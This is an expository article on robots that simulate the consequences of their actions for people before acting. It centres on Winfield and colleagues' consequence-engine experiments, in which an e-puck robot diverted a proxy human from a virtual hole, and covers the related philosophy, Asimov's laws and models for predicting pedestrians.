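# Robots that simulate the consequences of their actions for people before acting

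## What a simulation-based internal model is

A simulation-based internal model is a simulation, running inside a robot's control system, of the robot itself, its surroundings and the other agents in them. The robot uses it to test possible actions before taking one. *Robots with Internal Models*, by the roboticist Alan Winfield (2014), explains the idea with a robot and a person both heading for a deep hole. The robot can go ahead to the left, straight on, ahead to the right, or stand still. It simulates all four actions and scores the danger to each party from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If it goes left or stands still, it scores 0, but the person falls in and scores 10. If it goes straight on, both fall in. If it goes right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which scores 4 for each but keeps the person out of the hole. A robot with rules only for its own safety would go left or stand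 still, while one with rules that put the person first would step into the person's path. In 2014, Winfield and two colleagues built a robot that did the latter, with a second robot in the person's role.

### Reacting and looking ahead

The robot has to act before anything has happened to the person, who is still upright, walking, and some way off. No sensor reading indicates an emergency yet, so a robot that only responds to its sensors would not act.

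Most safety features on mobile robots are reactive in this way. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) list the usual ones as driving very slowly, flashing lights or sounding an alarm, and stopping when a proximity sensor detects an obstacle. They point out that safety then depends largely on the human's intelligence. A reactive robot with a good enough sensor would also stop at the edge of the hole, but it would do nothing to keep the person from walking in.

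A robot can use a simulation to predict what would happen if it carried out an action, and to choose among several possible next actions. The component that does this, the consequence engine, simulates each possible next action and predicts the outcome for the robot and for others.

The term "internal model" can mislead because control engineers already use it, typically for a set of equations that describes the machine under control and represents the outside world only as disturbances. Winfield's model includes the floor, the walls, the hole and anyone walking towards it.

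### Craik, Dennett and Hesslow

The idea is much older than the robots. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works by modelling. An engineer, for example, can work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. Craik described three steps: translate the external situation into symbols, work on those symbols to produce others, then translate the results back into events, or at least check them against events.

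Craik did not think that only minds could model the world. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like a tide, but it combined oscillations so that the result closely followed the water level at a given place. For Craik, a model has to work the same way as its object in the respects that matter at the time, and it is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. An organism carrying a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could compare alternatives and react to situations before they arose.

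The robot at the hole fits this description closely. A tracking system turns the scene into positions in a simulator, the simulator runs, and the chosen action goes to the motors. Craik also wrote that any working model is an analogy, and so must break down somewhere. Roboticists call this breakdown the reality gap, meaning the difference between a simulator's predictions and what happens in the physical world.

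The philosopher Daniel Dennett placed the same ability in an evolutionary sequence, the four-floor "Tower of Generate and Test", in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection across generations. Skinnerian creatures also learn during their lives, by trying actions and repeating the ones that work. Popperian creatures first test actions internally and discard the bad ones. Dennett named them for Karl Popper's remark, quoted in Kerr (2006), that such a design lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures borrow what others have discovered, chiefly through language. Winfield puts a robot with a consequence engine among the Popperian creatures.

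Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls his own creatures "cartoons or caricatures" of real minds and describes animals that fall between the levels of his tower. For example, a rat that learns in a single trial to avoid an ominous smell gets some of the benefit of looking ahead through a quick association, which Dennett describes as a simple substitute for a more comprehending model. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, worries that a tower may be the wrong picture because evolution branches, and asks where one ability must come before another.

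Blum and colleagues wrote the models of the environment and of the other robots into their robot by hand. The robot can therefore test actions in simulation, like Dennett's "Popperian" creatures, without first having learned by trial and error. "Popperian" is a fair description of how such a robot picks its next action, but it would be a mistake to infer anything from it about the rest of an animal's mind.

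Craik and Dennett both leave open how a brain would run the trial. Germund Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, gives a three-part answer. The brain can start an action and suppress it before any muscle moves. It can activate its sensory areas from within, much as a real stimulus would. Through learned association, a suppressed action can trigger the perception that would normally have followed it, which can then prompt another suppressed action, and so on. On this theory, thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. He cites an early imaging study in which people either made hand movements or only imagined them. Activity rose in the front of the frontal lobes in both groups, but only those who moved activated the primary motor cortex.

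*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) follows that theory more loosely than its title suggests. Hesslow avoids the term "internal model" because he thinks it sounds more explanatory than it is. He also holds that the brain simulates with the same machinery it uses to move and perceive, not a separate system. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, by contrast, has an explicit internal model in a separate module. They explain that cognitive science had not worked out the computations behind simulation, so they designed the module from an analysis of what it needed to do. The closest match to Hesslow's theory is probably in Winfield's 2014 design, where the simulated robot runs a copy of the real robot's controller.

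The more modest term "functional imagination" is enough for engineering purposes. In *Architectures for Functional Imagination*, Marques and Holland (2009) used it for a mechanism that lets an embodied agent simulate its own actions and their sensory consequences, and behave better as a result. The definition requires no inner experience. In a companion paper, *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, Marques, Holland and Newcombe identified five components that they thought might be both necessary and sufficient for it. Vanderelst and Winfield claim that their robot has a minimal version because it represents situations that have not occurred, simulates several alternative actions and evaluates the results.

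### Two robots from 2006

Robots had internal simulators before anyone tried to make robots ethical. *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator* describes early examples, including MURPHY, a robot arm that planned its movements offline in its simulator. Two robots from 2006 are the most relevant to later work.

The first robot, described in *Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), had four legs, eight motorised joints and no information about how its parts fitted together. It made an arbitrary movement, recorded its sensor readings, and generated 15 candidate models of its body that might explain them. Then it searched for the movement whose predicted results differed most between the models, since that would be the most informative, and performed it. After 16 rounds it took the best model and used it to work out how to walk. When the lower part of one leg came off,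 the robot resumed modelling, found that the leg had become shorter, and produced a new gait.

Recovering from damage by trial and error takes hundreds or thousands of physical tests. This robot needed 16 physical actions and about 250,000 simulated ones, which illustrates Craik's point that testing actions in a model takes fewer resources than testing them physically. The distances the robot covered differed somewhat from those its model predicted. The model included only the robot's body.

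Vaughan and Zuluaga (2006), in *Use Your Illusion*, added the robot's surroundings to the simulation. Their mobile robot rehearsed navigation tasks in a simulation of itself and its environment, although it had no model of many of its internal processes. They suggested that rehearsal is most useful when a task has a high risk of robot "death", because the robot can fail in simulation without being harmed. Winfield calls this perhaps the first experimental proof that a robot can use a model of itself to anticipate and avoid unsafe actions.

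In both cases, only outcomes for the robot counted. The person at the hole makes the problem harder because the robot must also predict what that person will do.

### Two ways to predict another person

Theory of mind is the general ability to explain and predict one's own and other people's actions, usually by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. Philosophers and psychologists have two main competing accounts of how people do this.

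Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the hole while looking at a phone. According to theory theory, an onlooker applies a general rule about people, roughly that someone absorbed in a phone keeps walking. Such rules may be innate or learned, and together they form a kind of folk theory. According to simulation theory, the onlooker runs their own decision process as if they were in the pedestrian's place, and concludes that they wouldn't see the hole either.

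This simulation theory differs from Hesslow's, which is about thinking in general, although the names are nearly the same and the robot papers draw on both. Hesslow himself separates the two, but allows that the mechanism he describes probably also operates when people understand one another.

In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) describes the robot at the hole as a hybrid of the two accounts. It predicts its own behaviour by simulation, using a copy of its own controller. It predicts the person's behaviour by a simple rule, usually a ballistic model, which assumes that the person will keep the same heading and speed. Winfield says he has no principled preference for simulation theory and adopted it because robots of this kind offer a practical way to build it. He also says that he and his colleagues recognised the experiments as being about theory of mind only after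 they had done them.

A mixture of this sort would not surprise some philosophers. *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* argues against sorting all the proposals into two rival camps and recommends asking which mechanism produces a given prediction. That question has a definite answer for a robot because a person wrote its code.

### Asimov's laws and the kind of ethics involved

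Predicting that a person will fall does not settle what to do about it. For that the experimenters needed rules, and they took them from fiction. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, as printed in *I, Robot* (1950), are in substance:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
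3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first or second law.

The earliest robot appeared to follow the first and third of these laws. In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) says this was close to an accident, because the group set out to test a consequence engine and ended up with a minimally ethical robot. He adds that they do not claim it is ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept. Vanderelst and Winfield later used all three laws, again as a test code they did not endorse. They knew the standard objection that the laws can conflict, but chose them because they are specifically about how robots should treat people, unlike general theories such as utilitarianism.

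The robot applies the laws in a consequentialist way. Consequentialism is the family of moral theories that judge an action by its outcomes. In its simplest form, the right action is the one that leads to the best results, whatever kind of action it is.

Consequentialist ethics suits a machine that predicts outcomes, and Winfield says openly that he chose it for practical reasons. A robot can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build one that acts from duty or virtue. When he asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether the robot counted as ethical at all, she gave a limited yes, because consequences matter to some degree in almost any plausible moral theory. A robot that takes them into account is therefore attending to one kind of moral consideration, but this falls far short of choosing the right action all things considered.

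Her reply appears in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), where Winfield also places the robot on a scale devised by the philosopher James Moor. Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

| Kind of agent | What qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its use has good or bad effects | A knife |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design avoids bad effects | A blunt plastic airline knife; a robot that stops when someone steps in front of it |
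| Explicit ethical agent | It can reason about ethics | Winfield's robot, in his view |
| Full ethical agent | It can make moral judgements and justify them | An adult human of sound mind |

Winfield places the robot in the third row, arguing that it reasons about ethics because it models the consequences of each action and applies rules to choose between them. He doesn't place the robot, which he calls an "ethical zombie", in the fourth row because it has to follow the harm-minimising rules in its code and cannot justify a decision afterwards.

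Placing this robot in the third row is generous, because it reasons about where bodies will end up but never examines the fixed rule that makes up the ethical part. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves describe an explicitly ethical robot as one able "to both choose and justify" its actions. This robot meets half of that description, since it can choose its actions but cannot justify them.

### Simulation and logic

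Most earlier work on machine ethics took a different approach. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an ethical governor for military robots capable of lethal force. This separate part of the control system uses formal reasoning to check each proposed action against predefined ethical constraints before the robot may carry it out. Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer is also a separate part of the control system, and it can forbid or impose an action. Keeping the ethical part separate allows a last check before the robot moves and lets engineers examine that part on its own.

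Logical checking and simulation work differently. For example, a robot may be required not to let a person come to harm through inaction. A logical checker can establish whether standing still violates this constraint if it has already been given the fact that the person will fall if the robot stands still. In an unfamiliar scene, the checker may lack this fact, but simulation can supply it. Simulation alone, however, produces a pair of danger scores for each action without indicating whose score matters more. Somebody has to write a rule for that, and it can be a logical rule.

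The two approaches can be combined, and Vanderelst and Winfield offer theirs as an addition to logical frameworks. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had already combined them in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), which rebuilt the choice between simulated outcomes as explicit rules. According to the survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the new version replaced numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. This allowed formal verification, a systematic check that the program always chooses as its rules require.

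This kind of verification checks only the robot's choice, not the predictions it is based on. If the simulator predicts that a person will stop at the edge and the person keeps walking, a correct proof about the rules does not help. Testing whether the whole robot behaves well requires experiments, which another survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), describes as expensive and in need of care.

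## Building the prediction loop and testing a first rescue

The first rescue involved small wheeled robots on a laboratory floor. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, started with an ordinary mobile robot, which repeatedly senses its surroundings, plans and acts. They added a prediction loop, built around the consequence engine, that returns its results in time to affect the robot's next action.

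### From the tracker to the motors

The loop starts with an object tracker, which locates the robot, the other agents, and fixed features of the scene such as walls and holes. It also measures the speed and heading of anything that moves, because the simulator needs both to predict its motion.

The consequence engine then recreates the scene in its simulator. A world model holds the terrain, obstacles and hazards, and a robot model imitates the robot's body, sensors and motors. The simulated robot runs a copy of the real controller, so if something is in the way of the action being tested, the robot swerves and the prediction includes the swerve.

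The engine simulates the first candidate action for a fixed look-ahead time, then records where everyone ended up and whether anyone hit anything. It then resets the scene and simulates the next action. Developers normally use robot simulators to test code before putting it on a real robot. Winfield pointed out that to work inside a robot, such a simulator must also start from a real scene, return to exactly that scene after every run, and output the final state in a form that another program can score.

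The action evaluator gives each predicted outcome one danger value for the robot and one for each of the other agents. These values cover only physical consequences, so a fall into the hole scores 10 whoever falls. The safety and ethical logic, an early version of the ethical layer, then applies the rules about whose danger counts for more. After the engine has tested the complete set of actions, it sends its results to action selection, the part of the robot's ordinary controller that chooses what to do.

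An example from Winfield's 2014 chapter shows how the engine and the controller divide the work. A robot is alone, with a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead. In simulation, it hits the wall after 5 cm if it moves ahead left, falls into the hole after 10 cm if it moves straight ahead, and travels 20 cm unharmed if it moves ahead right. If it stands still, nothing happens. The engine passes the two safe actions to the controller without ranking them. The controller chooses ahead right because the robot has a destination to reach.

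This works as long as at least one action is safe. If all of them are dangerous, an engine that only labels actions "safe" or "unsafe" leaves the controller with nothing to choose from. An engine that rates actions on a scale of danger can still send the controller the least dangerous one.

### Why the engine runs beside the controller

The engine runs in parallel with the robot's main control loop and affects the robot only at action selection. Without the engine, the robot still drives, avoids obstacles and heads for its goal. It loses only the ability to predict what would happen if it did something else.

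One advantage is speed, because the controller doesn't have to wait for the engine before every command. In the 2014 robots, the controller ran ten times a second, while the engine took half a second to complete a round of predictions. Waiting would have made the robot react five times more slowly to a nearby obstacle.

A separate ethical layer is also easier to manage. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue that engineers could standardise the layer across many kinds of robot and swap one version for another when the job or the user changes. The layer also has access to all the data behind each decision, which would help investigators after a failure. They don't think animals work this way; brains probably use the same machinery for ethical decisions as for any others.

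Winfield went further and argued that, because of the parallel design, a robot with the engine cannot be less safe than the same robot without it. He reasoned that the engine can make two mistakes. It may judge a safe action to be unsafe, which makes the robot more cautious than necessary. It may also judge an unsafe action to be safe, and the robot may then take it, but the same robot without the engine would have taken it too.

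The argument has a gap, because the engine can make both mistakes at once. In the example of the robot between the wall and the hole, the controller might choose to go ahead right without the engine. If the engine wrongly blocks that action and wrongly allows ahead left, the robot drives into a wall it would otherwise have missed.

Rescue raises a bigger problem, because ruling out every action except one amounts to ordering that one. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), though, Winfield stressed that the engine only rules actions out and never gives the robot orders. In the example of the person and the hole, a robot without an engine might well go left and touch nobody, but the engine rules out everything except the collision. If the engine wrongly predicted the fall, the robot has bumped into someone who was in no danger. Later descriptions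 drop the restriction. Winfield wrote in 2018 that the engine might also recommend new actions to prevent an accident. A robot that can do this needs its own safety argument, because the claim that it is no worse than it would be without the engine no longer holds.

### Working through the hole example

These are the danger scores for the robot and the person at the hole, as Winfield and colleagues set them out:

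| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

The safety and ethical logic applies a rule to these numbers. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the logic outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it outputs the action or actions least dangerous for the person.

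The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, which means the robot's choice affects her, so the "otherwise" part of the rule applies. Only ahead right produces her lowest score, 4, so the logic passes on that action alone and the robot drives into her path. The rule does not use the robot's own scores here. It would still select ahead right if that action scored 10 for the robot, so it sets no limit on how much the robot should sacrifice.

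If the person were standing somewhere safe, out of the robot's way, she would score 0 in every row. The first half of the rule would then apply, and the robot could go ahead left, go ahead right or stand still. Going ahead right would also be safe for the robot, because there would be nobody to bump into. The first half of the rule also applies if she is so close to the edge that nothing can save her. She then scores 10 in every row, which counts as "equally safe", so the robot protects itself. That seems reasonable, provided the prediction is right.

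The logic can also put the robot at risk needlessly when the person is merely walking past. Suppose the robot would bump into her only if it went ahead right. Her scores are then 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they are not all equal, the logic again leaves out the robot's safety and passes three actions to the controller: ahead left, stand still and ahead. Going ahead would put the robot in the hole and benefit no one, but a controller with a goal on the far side might well pick it. The version of the engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* fixes this by filtering the actions twice, first keeping those that are best for the humans and then, among those, the ones that are best for the robot.

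Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, instead explains the choice of ahead right as the action with the lowest combined score. The sums are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so adding the scores gives the same answer as the if-then rule here, but it would not always do so. If the collision scored 7 for the robot instead of 4, ahead right would total 11, and a robot that minimised the sum would leave the person to fall, while the if-then rule would still send it to her.

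The numbers are illustrative. The team chose 4 for a low-speed collision because such a collision is unsafe but probably not serious, and did not base the value on injury measurements.

### The robots, the arena and the laptop

The team ran the experiment with e-pucks, small wheeled robots designed for teaching engineering, and fitted each with an extra board running Linux. One robot, A (for Asimov), had the consequence engine. Another, H, served as a proxy for the human and had no consequence engine.

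The arena measured 220 by 180 cm, and the hole was a virtual square of 60 by 60 cm. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) says the team just told A where the hole was. H did not have this information, so it could not distinguish the square from the rest of the floor.

A also relied on an external system to locate the other robot. Each robot had a small yellow "hat" with reflective spheres on it, and a Vicon motion-capture system around the arena tracked the spheres and sent A the robots' positions and headings. The only onboard sensors that mattered were the infra-red ones, which detect obstacles a few centimetres away.

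The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, needed more computing power than an e-puck had, so the team ran it on a laptop linked to the robot by WiFi. They also ran the rest of the consequence engine and the action selection on the laptop, to reduce network traffic and make the experiments easier to log. Winfield considers the simulator still "logically" inside the robot. This is reasonable for the computation, since a bigger robot could carry the laptop, but harder to argue for the motion capture. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, which used a similar set-up, describes its tracking as almost free of measurement noise and says that estimating other robots' positions from a camera would be difficult.

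H was programmed only to go straight and avoid obstacles. It used a method named after the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which proximity readings control the wheels directly so that the robot veers away from anything nearby. H moved at about 7 cm a second, and A could reach about 10. (The paper also lists a top speed of 1 metre per second, but this does not fit its statement that A covers at most 1 metre in 10 seconds.) A rescuer needs some speed advantage to intercept anybody. In their later experiments with humanoid robots, Vanderelst and Winfield deliberately slowed the proxy human to about 3 cm a second, against the rescuer's 8, so that the rescuer could intercept it from a wider range of positions.

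### From four actions to a grid

A robot limited to the example's four actions, going left, right, ahead or nowhere, would move clumsily, so the team laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a square metre of floor around the hole and the goal. Each point stood for the action of driving there, and some of the points lay inside the hole. Every half second, the engine simulated 10 seconds of each of the roughly 30 actions.

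The team could not assign danger scores to all these actions by hand, so it calculated them with potential functions. A potential function gives every point on the floor a value, like the height of a landscape, and the robot moves towards the better values. The first function pulled A towards its goal, and its value depended on the remaining distance. The second pulled A towards any robot in danger. It was zero unless the simulation predicted that another robot was about to enter the hole, in which case it outweighed the first.

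*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes the resulting score for each action as a weighted sum. Roughly, and with the weights left out:

*score = closeness to goal − danger to A − danger to H + closeness to H (only while H is in danger)*

The robot took the action with the highest score instead of running the if-then rule as written. Because the score was a sum, a large gain in one term could make up for a loss in another. With badly chosen weights, A might have let H fall to get closer to its goal. The team prevented this by choosing weights that made a serious danger enough to rule out an action.

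The team had programmed A to treat moving towards an endangered robot as good, so A did not discover the rescue just by simulating its options. The simulation determined when this pull towards H switched on and tested where each move would lead. Winfield and colleagues say the pull was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster. They report no runs without it, so it is hard to tell how well A would have done on prediction alone.

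### Trial 1: the robot alone

In the first trial, A was alone in the arena. The team placed A's start and goal so that the direct route led through the hole. Without the consequence engine, the pull towards the goal would have taken A into the hole.

The engine penalised every action that ended in the hole, and A went round it in every run. The recorded paths bend past one corner of the square hole and continue to the goal. Every half second, A picked a grid point based on its current position and drove towards it. These repeated choices produced a smooth detour that no one had programmed.

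The trial provided a baseline for A's path when only its own safety was at risk. It also showed that A would have driven into the hole without the engine, although any robot with a map and an ordinary route planner could avoid the hole too.

### Trial 2: the rescue

For the second trial the team kept A's start and goal the same and added H, pointing directly at the hole.

A typical run lasted about 15 seconds. At 2.4 seconds A was moving towards its goal as before, and H had set off for the hole. By 4 seconds the engine had predicted that H would go in, and A left its path. At 5.6 seconds A reached H and got in the way, so H's sensors picked up an obstacle and H veered off. By 9.4 seconds H was out of danger and A had turned back towards its goal, which it reached at 14.8 seconds.

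A turned H away from the hole in every run. A's path began and ended as it had in trial 1, so H's presence changed only the middle, where A made a detour. The two robots came close but did not crash. Winfield notes that the score of 4, which represents a collision in the worked example, in practice represented ordinary obstacle avoidance. A therefore lost some time and went nearer to another robot than it otherwise would have, but it never had to sacrifice itself as in the worked example.

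Winfield and colleagues report success in every run of the first two trials but do not give the number of runs for either. In a third trial, which added a second proxy human, A often saved neither proxy.

### How much the team had programmed in advance

The team gave A most of what it needed before trial 2 began. They supplied the position of the hole, defined entering the hole as danger, and wrote the arena into the simulator. They acknowledge that A could not have responded if its surroundings had changed. The grid of actions was the same in all the experiments. H was the same model of robot as A and ran a program the team had written, so it was far easier to simulate than a pedestrian.

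A therefore had to work out, from the robots' changing positions, whether H was heading for the hole and where to go to stop it from falling in. It did this in real time on real hardware, with robots that never started in exactly the same place. The simulation assumed that H travelled in a straight line, which was only roughly true. The errors stayed small enough because the engine replaced its predictions every half second using the robots' latest positions, and the predictions became more accurate as the two robots drew closer. This is the best evidence in the study that an internal simulation can run fast enough, and match the world closely enough, to guide an intervention at this scale.

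The 2014 trials are weaker evidence that the robot needed a simulation. With one hole in a known place and one robot heading for it, a few lines of geometry might have been enough to extend H's path, check whether it crossed the square, and if so send the robot to a point on the path. The argument for simulating is that it should carry over to other situations. Engineers normally try to list every hazard before a robot goes into use. Winfield hoped that a robot with an internal model could do without the list and deal with hazards nobody had foreseen, as long as it could perceive them and simulate their effects. The trials could not test this because the team had entered the only hazard by hand.

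The trials give a hint of generality, because the same engine, with the same set of actions, kept A out of the hole in trial 1 and H out of the hole in trial 2. But the pull towards an endangered robot is close to a special rescue routine, and two tasks around a single hole are not much variety.

The layout also helped, because A could reach H without crossing the hole, which is not true of every arrangement. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* rebuilt the scenario on a small grid and could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because in several positions the hole lay between the robot and a person. An engine can only choose the best of the available actions, and sometimes none of them would save the person.

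Winfield has said that, to the best of his knowledge, the e-puck experiment was the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. But *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, which he wrote with Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes the ethical systems that researchers had built up to then as generally only initial proofs of principle. In 2025 he wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and that there probably would not be for some years.

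The biggest simplification was H itself. H was programmed to veer away from anything that came near, so A diverted it from the hole by driving up close, without pushing or warning it. A person might step round the robot and keep walking towards the hole, stop to find out why it had approached, or trip over it.

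## Choosing a model of the person

The consequence engine needs a model of a pedestrian to predict what she will do. The simplest model projects her path as a straight line from her current position. Richer models estimate where she is going or what she has not noticed, which requires better sensors and more computing.

### The ballistic model

The ballistic model, which keeps a person's heading and speed constant, amounts to one line of arithmetic:

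*position after t seconds = position now + velocity × t*

A robot needs only two recent sightings of someone to apply this model, and the calculation takes almost no time. Winfield defends it as reasonable for a person who is looking at a phone while walking. For *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum and colleagues added obstacle avoidance, so that each simulated proxy human turned when it met a wall or another robot. This was accurate because their simulator ran the same controller code as the real proxy humans, which would be impossible with pedestrians. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour is vastly more complex, and they suggest that later robots should learn models of people that include intentions.

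The ballistic model fails when people turn or stop, and it gets less accurate as the look-ahead time grows. In the e-puck trials, H moved about 70 cm in ten seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover 14 metres, and few people cross that much of a room or a busy street without changing course. The model also predicts that anyone walking towards the hole will fall in, even someone who has seen it and means to walk round it, because until she turns she looks just like someone who has not seen it.

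Researchers have found the constant velocity model hard to beat. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, showed that it could outperform the best neural networks of the time. The networks had learned patterns specific to the places in their training data, which made them worse at predicting people elsewhere. Some current planners still use the model. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) uses it for pedestrians on straight paths, with a separate formula for people who walk in circles.

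### Guessing the destination

People usually walk towards something, and a robot that can guess their destination doesn't have to predict their path by extending their current line of motion. Vanderelst and Winfield tried this with two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot stood in for the human and the other acted as the rescuer. The only possible destinations were two small tables, A and B. The proxy human turned its head towards the table it was heading for, and the rescuer guessed the destination by choosing the table whose direction made the smaller angle with that gaze.

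In an invented example, with coordinates in metres, a person stands at (0, 0), table A is at (2, 1) and table B is at (2, −1). A is 26.6° to the left of straight ahead and B is 26.6° to the right. She is looking 15° to the left, which is 11.6° away from A and 41.6° away from B, so the robot infers that she is going to A and predicts a straight walk to it. If she were also moving in the direction of her gaze, the ballistic model would predict that she misses A by about 45 cm and continues to the wall.

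The guess also affects where the robot can step in. The program placed three evenly spaced points along the predicted path and discarded any that the proxy human would reach before the robot. In the example, the points could lie a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to A, with the robot starting at (2, −0.5). At the speeds of the real robots, about 3 cm a second for the person and 8 for the robot, the person would reach the first point after 19 seconds and the robot after 21, so the program would discard that point. It would keep the halfway point, which the robot would reach after 18 seconds and the person after 37.

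This method needs a list of destinations and a reliable view of where the person is looking. The experimenters supplied the list, and an overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions and orientations. Outside the laboratory, the person might be heading for a door between the two tables, and the rule would still assign her to one of the tables because it cannot return "somewhere else". She might also glance at a clock above A while walking to B. Her direction of travel would then be a steadier clue, but a robot has to watch her walk for a while to measure it.

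### What the robot takes for granted

Vanderelst and Winfield's robot made four assumptions about the person:

1. She moves in a straight line to her goal.
2. Her safety depends on her distance from the dangerous place.
3. She stops when she comes within 0.5 metres of the robot.
4. She prefers the robot to follow her orders.

Two of these concern her welfare and feed into the scores for each action. The other two predict her movements, and the rescue depends on the assumption that she will stop. That assumption was reliable in the laboratory because both robots ran a routine that stopped them at 0.5 metres.

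Vanderelst and Winfield say the model of the human may be the hardest part of the ethical layer to build. But they argue that it need only be as complex as the robot's job requires, and give the example of RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her from bed. Their argument is fair for a robot with one task and a patient who stays in place, but weaker for a robot that has to work on a pavement.

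In 2018, Winfield made explicit a further assumption behind the ethical robots, that the person is by default "irresponsibly unaware of danger". The straight-line prediction needs something like this, because a person who knew about the hole would be unlikely to walk into it. There is a good case for the default, because a person may fall if the robot wrongly assumes she knows about the danger, while the opposite mistake puts the robot in her way. But most people walking towards a staircase know it is there, and a robot that tried to rescue each of them would repeatedly block their way.

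### "Danger!" and the right to refuse help

In some experiments, the robot could call out "danger!" first. If the proxy human replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and did not intervene as the proxy headed for the danger zone.

Warning a person is less intrusive than blocking their path, and it lets someone who has chosen the risk refuse help. Suppose an electrician has to climb into the hole to mend a cable. Asimov's first law makes no exception for humans who accept the harm, so a robot that applied it strictly would obstruct her every time. If the robot warns her instead, she can say that she has understood and get on with her work.

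It is unclear, however, whether her answer is supposed to change the robot's prediction or what the robot is allowed to do. A person who knows about the hole will probably take care at the edge, but she is also entitled to take the risk. Winfield describes the robot as modifying its belief about the proxy human, which fits the first reading better. The two readings conflict if she replies "understood" and then walks briskly towards the edge while reading a message. The robot should step in if her reply was only evidence about what she would do, since her walking is better evidence, but it should leave her alone if the reply was a refusal of help.

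A spoken reply is weak evidence that a person can judge the danger. People say "OK" to things they have not listened to, and a small child or a person with dementia might give the right answer without understanding the risk. A deaf man who knows where the hole is would give no answer, and the robot would treat him as irresponsible. The electrician can accept a risk for herself but not for an apprentice following behind her. The experiments used another robot with a programmed reply as the proxy human, so they could test whether the classification changed but not how people would respond to the warning.

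### Modelling others by a rule or as oneself

Winfield calls the rescue robots' hybrid design ST+TT, for simulation theory and theory theory, because the robots simulate themselves but predict others by a rule. In his alternative, ST+ST, the robot models the other agent the same way it models itself. It loads the other's situation into its own consequence engine and runs it to predict what the other would choose to do.

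This can take far more computing. A robot with 30 possible actions has 30 simulations to run in the simpler design, but 900 if it also allows the other agent 30 replies to each action. The larger worry is that people are not robots, and Winfield accepts that theory of mind works best between members of the same kind, as when someone understands a partner better than a cat. To defend extending a robot's theory of mind to people, he cites Gray and Breazeal, who built a robot that simulated a human's view of its actions. They argue that a robot has a basis for modelling human actions and their consequences because humans and robots both have bodies that sense and affect the physical world.

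In *Rational imitation for robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used the ST+ST design to infer why another robot had taken a particular route. They took the idea from studies in which fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp with her head. The infants often copied her, but they did so less often when her hands had been occupied. In that case, they seem to assume that she used her head only because her hands were busy.

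In the robot version, one NAO walked to a goal while another observed it. The observer then planned its own route between the same two points, with the same obstacles in the way, and compared the costs:

*cost difference = |cost of observed route − cost of planned route|*

The observer used route length as a proxy for energy. If the observed and planned routes were close in length, it concluded that the demonstrator had only wanted to reach the goal. If the difference was large, it added the midpoint of the observed route as a required stop, then planned and compared again. It could keep adding stops until the lengths roughly matched. It presumed that these stops were the demonstrator's subgoals.

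The experiment had three main conditions. When the demonstrator went directly to the goal, the imitator did the same. When the demonstrator made a detour across open floor, the imitator went by way of the midpoint, as if the detour had mattered. When obstacles forced the demonstrator to detour, the imitator ignored the detour and went straight to the goal from its own starting place.

A fourth condition shows the limits of this approach. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed the demonstrator to follow the detour from the open-floor condition, but with the obstacles present. The imitator again ignored the detour, because it had no access to the demonstrator's instructions and could judge only whether the route was longer than necessary. It would make the same mistake with a person who wanted to walk that way and would have done so with or without the obstacles.

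The method can discover a subgoal that nobody listed, which the smallest-angle rule cannot do. But it infers the subgoal from a completed walk, and a robot at the hole has to act before the walk is over.

### From proxy humans to people

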